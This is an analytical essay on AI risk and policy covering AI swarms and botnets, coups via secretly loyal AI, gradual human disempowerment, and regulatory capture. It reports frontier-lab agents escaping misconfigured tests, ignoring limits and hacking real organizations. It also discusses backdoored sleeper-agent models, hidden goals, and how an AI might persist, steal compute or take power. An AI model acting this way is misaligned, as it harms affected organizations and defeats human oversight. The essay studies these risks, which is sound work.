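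Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during incorrectly configured tests. In one case, a harmful software package made by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. These cases make it harder to blame careless staff at one company, but they also show how often faulty tests are involved. Better isolation would have prevented much of the harm at both companies, but the models would still have tended to ignore limits. That tendency matters more when customers use similar agents on systems that need an internet connection.

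### Amodei's botnet projection

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September 2026, Amodei (2026) says that within 6–12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage." He presents this as a worry and gives no calculation for the figure, which is at least 20 times the White House estimate of the damage from NotPetya.

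Amodei explicitly assumes that the swarm would be more capable than OpenAI's but similarly misaligned. Greater capability is plausible if AI keeps improving quickly. The swarm would be similarly misaligned only if developers had not corrected the faults that training introduced, but OpenAI has announced changes to its training, and Amodei wants companies to slow down partly to allow time for such work. His estimate also makes little allowance for better defenses. If AI finds and repairs flaws faster over the same months, a more capable swarm might not get much further than OpenAI's did.

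A lasting botnet would also have to keep running after the test that produced it ended. The agents in July ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded when most of them stopped. Ordinary hijacked computers can carry out simple commands but could not run a frontier model, so the agents would have to keep using their developer's machines unnoticed, copy the model elsewhere or steal computing power. Criminals already steal computing power, and TechRadar reports cases in which they ran up fraudulent bills of more than $100,000 a day on victims' cloud accounts, though bills that large tend to attract attention. Agents could also leave behind simpler programs that spread on their own, as NotPetya did.

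The agents would also need a reason to take over so many computers. Instrumental convergence could give them one, but the agents at Hugging Face were looking for something specific, and some moved on when they did not find it. A criminal could instead supply the reason by giving a swarm the goal of building a botnet, in which case the swarm would not have to be misaligned.

The damage a botnet does depends on how its owner uses it. Even a very large one might only send spam, but it could also knock banks and hospitals offline for weeks, which could be a catastrophe. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage makes most sense if the swarm disrupts essential services and specialists can't restore them quickly. The shortage of specialists in October 2026 makes slow repair easier to believe. The claim that the swarm could take over the entire internet goes much further, because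 the swarm would have to defeat well-defended networks as well as neglected ones.

Amodei claims only that a swarm could be capable of this, so a year in which it doesn't happen would not prove him wrong. A better test would be whether agents can take over simulated networks that people are actively defending, and keep control while the defenders try to remove them.

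## Seizure of power by a few people, and gradual loss of human influence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because they ignored their instructions, but AI systems that follow instructions perfectly could also be dangerous if they all obey the same few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use such systems to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Forethought, which published the paper, is a research institute that studies how the world might change as AI becomes very advanced.

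People could also lose control of their societies without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow, unplanned decline in which AI replaces people in so many roles that their wishes stop mattering. Both arguments rest on the idea that ordinary people have influence partly because the powerful need their work.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. One commander later testified that the president had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

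AI could remove this protection by doing the jobs of the people who might refuse. A government with robot soldiers would not need to win over human ones, and a strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. Amodei similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats today need people to carry out their repression, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be.

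Current AI can't replace an army or a civil service. Forethought assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and robots that can do physical work. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But cheap robots would help someone seize power only if they could do a soldier's job, and Forethought accepts that this would take significant technical progress.

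### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups easier. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. This could happen without anyone plotting a coup. A head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably ask that military AI follow his orders, and its designers might train it to obey both him and the law without settling which takes priority. Current military systems leave legal judgments to human operators, but a fully autonomous weapon would have to make them itself. Many people would be reluctant to let a machine refuse a general's order, and in a war there would be little time to debate the question.

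An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company, who could order the company's AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next model. Each model could then pass it on to its successor, and the army could eventually buy weapons that run on one of these models.

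Experiments show that parts of this are possible. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, though a hidden trigger for bad code is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. Auditors may therefore be able to detect a secret loyalty if companies give them enough access. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to build one into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

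Exclusive access means that a few people control AI far better than everyone else's. This could be dangerous even if the army had no autonomous weapons, because the AI could help with hacking, propaganda and political strategy. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would matter more if progress sped up. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone produces as much progress as three years at the recent pace. That would be a ninefold speedup. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speedup to AI at Anthropic, but people still do much of the research there, so their figure doesn't rule out a much larger speedup later. If progress were nine times as fast, a company with a four-month lead could have the equivalent of ChatGPT while its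 rivals had GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019.

### One coup from start to finish

Forethought combines all three risk factors in a story set in 2030. The US government merges frontier AI development into a single project and puts a scientist named Nathan Reeves in charge. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, which leaves few colleagues who could object or even see what he is doing.

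Reeves at first fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons, and has no plan to rule the country. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his AI researchers do so. Outside inspectors test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because the project's abilities far exceed theirs. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves. When the president later tries to escalate a confrontation with another country, Reeves sends robots to encircle the White House. The generals cannot override the machines, and he makes himself head of state.

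The plot works only if one project is far ahead of everyone else, the military relies on it for most of its autonomous weapons, and inspectors miss the loyalty in every generation of models. If the military bought from several independent developers, one set of machines could resist another. If separate human teams still controlled each stage of training, Reeves would need accomplices. Forethought recommends both measures. But a plotter might not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

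Reeves also has to be right that his own AI is loyal to him. Forethought notes that a misaligned system could help someone take power and then take it for itself. Reeves would have no human staff left to warn him of this. The risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but some people who attempt coups are careless.

Forethought describes other routes, such as hacking an army's autonomous weapons or secretly building new ones. In the most plausible route, an elected leader could use AI to produce propaganda, watch opponents and find gaps in the constitution, and gradually free himself from the courts and the legislature. This doesn't require autonomous weapons, and leaders have done it without AI.

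### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies. A less obvious reason is that economies, cultures and states cannot function without people, so they tend to fail if they neglect people too badly. It is hard to see how much this second protection matters because nobody has ever lived without it.

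People earn wages by working and spend them on things they want. Pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. A café owner sells good coffee because he needs his customers' money, whether or not he cares about them, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, the money will go elsewhere. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that don't, and people will have less reason to spend years learning skills that machines are about to acquire.

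In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many of them cannot afford necessities.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of AI helping to preserve an idea. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality named Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became training data for later models. Even a model from Meta could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies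 now usually train their chatbots not to imitate it.

States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. This gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that got its tax revenue from AI companies and defended itself with machines would have less reason to do either.

### How each loss makes the others worse

People could try to use one of these systems to repair another. Voters could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, or public opinion could turn against firms that dismiss their staff. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such remedies would weaken just as people came to need them. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money to lobby and to persuade the public, and the resulting laws would bring them still more. People without jobs could not strike. Their government would depend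 less on their taxes, and might also use AI to shape what they read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organize.

All of this could happen without a plot or a misaligned model, since every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough. They think the process could end in human extinction, because keeping billions of people alive takes a great deal of land and energy that AI-run businesses could use for something else.

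Early layoffs could also provoke resistance. While most people still had jobs, savings and votes, they might demand taxes and protections before the companies were strong enough to prevent them. A slow transition would give people more chances to do this than a fast one.

### Owners, voters and loyal assistants

People might keep their influence by owning the machines. Retired people already live largely on pensions and savings, and in many countries politicians are very careful not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that income from capital could keep people comfortable, but expect AI to make more and more of the economic decisions. The comparison with retired people is also limited, because their countries still need younger people's work. Many people own almost nothing, so ownership would protect a small group far better than everyone else.

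Amodei worries about that small group. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to roughly $600 billion now. In January 2026, Amodei put Elon Musk's at about $700 billion. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. But great wealth does not always bring political control. For example, the US government broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911.

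The right to vote does not depend on having a job, so elections could continue. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test of whether elections would be enough to preserve people's influence, because their governments need less from taxpayers. Political scientists have found that oil wealth tends to help autocrats stay in power. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. Even so, Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so it has not faced the full change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

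A more hopeful possibility is that everyone will have a loyal AI assistant, which could explain proposed laws, negotiate with employers and warn people that they were losing influence. This is a serious objection to the slow scenario, which depends on people failing to notice or to act together, because good advice would help with both. But it would not remove competitive pressure. A loyal assistant might correctly tell each company that it will go bankrupt unless it automates. An ordinary person's assistant might also have to negotiate with a company's AI that has far more computing power.

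Institutions have adapted to new technology before. After industrialization, many countries introduced labor laws, pensions and wider voting rights. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people won these reforms partly because employers and governments needed them. But they go too far when they claim that decision-makers who resist replacing people will eventually lose out to those who don't. Rich countries have kept long holidays and expensive environmental rules for decades without being overtaken by countries that have neither. Competition is harsher in war and finance, so people may lose influence there and keep it elsewhere.

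*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this argument and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It finds that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That is doubtful, because data centers and chip factories need investors, functioning suppliers and stable governments. Mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or political unrest that stops AI development before people permanently lose control.

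### Why the slow scenario is hard to test

A coup is easy to recognize once it happens, but a slow loss of influence may never have a decisive moment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as caused by many AI systems, without a single defining event. The early stages might even look like success. Rising wages would not count against the scenario, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

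The steady share of US income going to workers shows that the process had not gone far there when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI could do most jobs. As AI spreads, researchers could track workers' share of income, governments' reliance on wage taxes, and how often people overrule AI decisions. A sustained fall in the first two would support the economic part of the argument.

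The claim that governments and cultures then stop serving people would be harder to test. The best evidence would come from countries where human work had lost most of its value, and by then it might be too late to reverse the change. This is a good reason to start measuring early, but it also lets supporters of the claim explain away reassuring evidence for a long time. Parts of the coup scenario are easier to test, because researchers can already check whether auditors find hidden goals and whether models refuse to help with illegal seizures of power.

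### Why fewer developers could mean more danger

In this scenario, AI companies are themselves a possible source of the danger, whereas critics in the debate about regulatory capture usually ask whether companies exaggerate dangers from terrorists, criminals or the machines themselves. Amodei conceded this in January 2026, when he ranked the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He reasoned that the companies have the expertise and computing power but lack a state's legitimacy, and that much of what they would need to do is illegal. This order is convenient for the head of an American AI company, though he admitted that including companies at all was awkward for him. According to Fortune (2026), he said on a podcast that he was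 "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the industry, "almost by accident."

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei noted that companies such as Britain's East India Company had grown powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

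If he is right, regulatory capture could do more than raise prices or keep out competitors. Forethought says a leading developer could prolong its lead by lobbying for restrictions on rivals, and notes that national security might be a plausible justification. A safety rule that left fewer developers, perhaps because small companies could not afford to comply, might make it easier to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and reduce the pressure to race. But it would also leave fewer outsiders with the skill to audit the leading company, and fewer alternative suppliers for the army. Forethought acknowledges both the benefits and the drawbacks, and recommends against merging development into one project unless reducing other risks requires it.

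Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink anyway, partly because the cost of staying at the frontier grows about 2.5-fold each year. But it also presents evidence against this. One dataset of the most expensive models includes four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so other developers can often catch up with today's best models within a year or two. This offers some protection against a permanent monopoly, but less if progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive.

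Having more developers would not necessarily reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment, because competition drives that scenario and a crowded industry may sell cheap replacements for human workers sooner. With fewer developers, the change might come more slowly, although the companies that buy AI would still compete with one another. A government might therefore want more developers if it is worried about coups, but perhaps not if it is worried about a slow loss of influence.

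Publishing a model's weights involves a similar conflict, because it prevents the developer from keeping the model's abilities to itself but also gives them to anyone who wants to make a weapon. Forethought recommends widely sharing AI that gives strategic advice, offering hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and keeping military research under the supervision of several government bodies. This could spread power without giving everyone the most dangerous tools, but it depends on those bodies remaining independent of one another.

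Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing covers hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but does not explicitly require a test for secret loyalty to the head of the company that built the model. He argues separately that AI companies need more internal checks than most businesses, and gives as one example Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Forethought's more demanding recommendations include security that even a chief executive cannot bypass and outside auditors who can examine a model's training data. A law that applied these requirements only to developers of the most capable models would restrict the largest companies without putting the same burden on smaller competitors.

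## How safety rules can protect the firms they regulate

A company can profit from a costly safety rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how industries profit from their own regulation in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that regulation is generally acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." For example, an industry may want a subsidy, help keeping prices up, or control over who enters its market.

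Industries often get their way because a few firms have a lot to gain and everyone else has little to lose. If a rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and the money goes to five firms, each firm gains $20 million a year, enough to justify hiring lobbyists, while few customers will write to a politician over $1. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and thinks legislators should mostly rely on existing general laws against fraud and harm.

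### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Politicians seldom defend a rule by saying it protects large firms. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules can win public support anyway. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the ban because they think Sunday drinking is wrong, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, benefit because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't have to work together, and a politician who supports the ban can please both while talking only about morality.

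The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves AI companies as the likely bootleggers. Yandle's Baptists are sincere, so the comparison doesn't question the advocates' honesty, and his theory doesn't show whether they are right. It is more useful for predicting the details of a law, because bootleggers want a law that closes liquor shops without stopping people from drinking.

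American coal policy shows how much a rule's details can matter. In the late 1970s, federal rules in effect required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and coal producers in the eastern states wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have switched to low-sulfur coal from the West. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in their 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* that the scrubber requirement made clean air much more expensive than necessary. A plain limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to meet it.

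Also in 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost for each unit it sells and $3 to its rivals' cost. If the rivals raise their prices by $3, the large firm can do the same and earn $2 more per unit. It gains overall unless the higher price drives away too many customers. A fixed cost, which is the same however much a firm sells, can make a small firm's whole business unprofitable even though it doesn't make each additional sale more expensive.

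### Hurting rivals or weakening the rules

Companies can also profit by keeping regulation weak. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers. The agency had accepted meals and gifts from the companies it regulated and approved inspection reports without properly checking them. The oil companies benefited from this weak oversight without needing a rule that hurt their competitors.

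*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A company that persuades a government to adopt a good rule has not captured it, even if the company profits. A bad rule that a government writes without industry influence is not capture either. The definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. In interviews, Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals for AI regulation.

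The two forms of capture call for opposite remedies. People who mainly fear rules that hurt small competitors will want fewer rules or more exemptions, but companies trying to weaken the rules also seek exemptions. Dickinson's advice to pass few new laws would prevent harmful barriers to entry, but it would also give companies that want no regulation most of what they want.

### One compliance cost, two firms

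This example uses invented numbers. A law requires every AI developer to test its models, write safety reports and hire an outside auditor, which costs $2 million a year regardless of the developer's size. One developer has $20 million in revenue and another has $20 billion, and each normally keeps 10% of its revenue as profit.

| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | $20 billion |
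| Profit before the law | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Compliance cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Profit after the law | Nothing | $1.998 billion |
| Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt | Nothing | $2 million |

Complying with the law takes a thousand times larger share of the smaller firm's revenue than of the larger firm's, and it wipes out the smaller firm's profit. Yet the larger firm may not gain much. If the smaller firm closes and half of its customers switch, the larger firm gains $10 million in revenue and $1 million in profit, which is less than it pays to comply. The law would have to close more than two such firms before the larger firm made a net gain. A better reason for the larger firm to want the law is that one of these small firms might otherwise become a serious competitor.

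An exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue spares smaller firms the cost of compliance, but it creates a barrier at the threshold. A firm with a 10 percent profit margin makes about $50 million on revenue just below $500 million. If compliance costs $2 million, the firm needs $520 million in revenue to make the same profit after crossing the threshold, which most growing firms could manage. But if compliance costs $50 million, the firm needs $1 billion in revenue, and might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

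Many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A new company could cross it by training a large model with investors' money before it has any revenue. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a fixed threshold will cover more models as the frontier advances, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He also notes that several thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which were at the frontier but owed much of their ability to later stages of training.

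The exemption may not protect a small firm from the effects of duties placed on its suppliers. Suppose the smaller firm in the example builds its product on a free open-weight model, and the law makes that model's publisher responsible for what people do with altered copies. The publisher can't guarantee that those copies will keep their safeguards, as Ball notes, so it might stop releasing models. If the smaller firm then has to pay an extra $1 million a year for a hosted model, it loses half its profit even though it has no legal duties itself, and the money may go to one of the large developers.

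The example leaves out the law's benefits. If the open-weight model could help someone start a pandemic, stopping its publication might be worth far more than the profits of a few small firms.

### Airlines and websites

The clearest historical case of regulation protecting established firms is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes between US states from 1938. Stigler pointed out in 1971 that the board had not let any new major airline start business since its creation. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to offer scheduled domestic flights and approved none.

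Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The Board did not control flights within a single state, and in the mid-1970s a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost roughly half as much as many regulated flights of similar length. Most large airlines opposed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which phased out the Board's control of fares and routes. But they had not been making enormous profits, partly because they competed for passengers by offering more frequent flights and better service.

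This is strong evidence about a regulator that can refuse entry, but much weaker evidence about safety rules in general. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated airline safety both before and after 1978. After that year, new airlines still had to meet its standards, but they no longer had to persuade the Board that the country needed another airline. A government that licenses AI developers could avoid some of the Board's faults by licensing every applicant that meets a published standard.

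The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison because it set rules of conduct instead of limiting entry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share.

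The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Large technology companies had lobbied to weaken the law, and they gained market share anyway. The study doesn't show that Google or Facebook captured the law. Concentration can therefore rise as a side effect of a rule that the largest firms didn't want.

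### What studies of AI policy have found

Most research on AI finds companies trying to weaken or avoid rules, not to burden their rivals. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Interviewees described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute threshold. Small companies can seek weaker rules too. Two interviewees mentioned Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

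Only three interviews covered companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those interviewees doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business, an argument that is weaker now. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The $2 million in the example would be only 0.2% of that. This argument holds for companies trying to reach the frontier, but not for the many smaller firms that adapt existing models.

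Another interviewee did suggest that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their rivals have to catch up. Most interviewees did not think that US AI policy was already captured. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that builds general-purpose models, so the interviews show what informed outsiders suspected at the start of 2024.

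Companies can also weaken regulation with technology that has a real protective use. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) analyzes six kinds of technology and practice, including encryption, artificial training data and safety tests. Encryption, for example, can keep messages private and also spare a company the cost of answering official requests to read them. The paper leaves open whether the technologies work as advertised. Its analysis is conceptual, so it identifies ways to avoid or influence regulation but doesn't measure how often companies use them.

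Frontier AI developers present their safety tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they have also called the science of testing too young for detailed laws. Anthropic made the second argument in 2024 about a California bill. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can revise its own policy faster than a legislature can revise a law. But calling the science too young can justify delay indefinitely unless the company says what would count as mature.

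Yew and Judge also treat open-source exemptions as a tool of large companies. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law did so with some exceptions. Critics of strict safety laws usually see open-weight developers as likely victims of capture. Both views may be right, because the same exemption can protect a university laboratory and spare a large company like Meta some of its legal duties.

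Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 methods of influence, ranging from lobbying to retaliation against critics, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, half of which involved the ten most common methods. All ten were ways of shaping public debate, influencing policy directly or getting around existing law. None came from the category that includes pressure on competitors. The most common argument reported in support of such influence, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

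The total of 249 does not measure how much capture takes place, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure it. They chose 25 of the articles because they concerned capture and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around major AI policy events. The categories also left a lot of room for judgment. Two people read each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 they did not agree on a single method until they had discussed it. The list of methods includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be a serious offense but does not by itself show that a company has captured a regulator.

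According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Metcalf's "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025) argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to exploitation by powerful incumbents seeking economic or political advantage. The argument is about what such rules make possible, not how often incumbents have exploited them.

The evidence that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information is weak, at least in public consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. But companies that can meet officials in private don't have to persuade them by citing evidence in public comments. The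 paper also cites a warning from Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

These studies don't show that attempts to burden rivals are rare. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts before most of the major American fights over frontier AI laws, and the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied end in early 2025. Attempts to weaken a rule are also easier to see, because they can leave a deleted clause or a new exemption, while a firm that quietly supports a costly rule can look public-spirited. Still, the research gives no reason to assume that a company involved in AI policy usually wants stricter laws.

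### What a motive proves

People should give less weight to a company's warnings about AI danger if the company would profit from being believed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model is dangerous. A neutral expert would call the model dangerous 80% of the time if it were, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The expert's warning should raise that person's estimate to 47%. A company that would profit from the warning might call the model dangerous 90% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it weren't. The company's warning should raise the estimate only to 11%.

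A motive can make a warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger without making it evidence of safety, as in this example with invented numbers. The chance that the warning is true does not fall below the original 10%, because the company would still be slightly more likely to give the warning if it were true.

The motive behind a claim matters much less when other people can check it. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's estimate of how much of a hacking campaign AI had carried out, so the company's honesty matters a great deal there. Carlsmith's argument about loss of control has premises that anyone can dispute, and it would be just as strong or weak if a chip manufacturer had written it. Companies can still influence which questions researchers study and which results they see, so it helps if outsiders can repeat the experiments and choose their own.

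Accusations of capture can also be self-interested, and they too should be judged on the evidence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, uses its title as a term for cases where industry interests complain of capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies whose accusations seem to serve their interests. An investor in small AI firms may gain from defeating a safety law, but the law might still be harmful. Others can calculate what it would cost those firms without relying on the investor's word.

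### Four tests

*Whom does the rule burden?* Judging from the worked example, it helps to check whether compliance costs are fixed or grow with the firm, what happens at the threshold, and whether duties fall on open-weight publishers or their customers. An unequal burden is suspicious if a cheaper rule would provide the same protection, as with the coal scrubbers. It is easier to defend if small firms pose the same danger as large ones, which may be true for some specialized biological tools.

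A rule can also burden too few companies. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about shifting requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines this arrangement in an economic model, in which one company creates a general-purpose system and others adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak rules on the adapters alone can make the final product less safe than no rules would, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. These results come from a simplified model, not from measurements of real companies.

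What a firm does when a bill is pending is better evidence of its motives than its general praise for regulation. A company that wants to burden its rivals can be expected to support a strict bill with high fixed costs, while one that wants weak rules can call for regulation in speeches and then oppose each actual bill or ask for exemptions. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, so letters, proposed amendments and lobbying records are better evidence than interviews with chief executives. The positions of trade associations also matter, because an association can oppose a bill on behalf of members that prefer to stay silent. But a company may oppose a bill because it is badly written, so its stated objections and its reaction to amendments should be considered too.

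If a company voluntarily delays a profitable product because of a danger, that is better evidence that it believes in the danger than warnings alone. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its new safety policy would not "alter current uses of Claude" or disrupt the availability of its products. A promise that changes nothing at first may matter later, but until the company has to give something up, it is weak evidence of that belief.

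Voluntary spending can also give a company a selfish reason to support a law. If the larger firm in the example already spends $2 million a year on testing and audits, a law requiring them costs it nothing extra, while each competitor that has not done this work must pay the full amount. The spending is good evidence that the company takes the danger seriously, but the company may also want to burden its rivals.

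Yew and Judge compare outside testing of AI with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies an incentive to rate them well. An AI assessor's independence likewise depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who can end its contract and who decides what the public may read. Yew and Judge note that even the UK AI Security Institute often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them.

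Ball proposes private assessors that the government would authorize and oversee. Developers that chose to join would receive protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Competition among assessors might encourage better and cheaper methods, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. But if developers can choose their assessor, a lenient one may attract more business, as with the rating agencies. A government agency would not have that incentive, but it could still lack independence, as the Minerals Management Service did.

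## The 2023 proposal to license AI developers

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license companies like his. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Critics soon argued that OpenAI wanted rules its smaller competitors could not meet.

### What Altman asked for

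Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would adopt. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, including tests of whether it could copy itself and escape. Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether models met the standards.

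Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold for a license was by the amount of computation used in training, though the government would have to adjust the figure as methods became more efficient. He would have preferred to base it on what models can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to influence people's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. The first is so broad that it might have covered ChatGPT, but Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licenses for the more powerful systems that would come as the industry approached AGI, not for what current models could do.

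Altman repeatedly said that the law should not hold back small companies, independent researchers or open-source projects. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not propose exempting small developers completely, because a smaller model can also do great harm. The following week, OpenAI published a post on superintelligence that proposed letting companies and open-source projects build models below a high threshold without licenses or audits.

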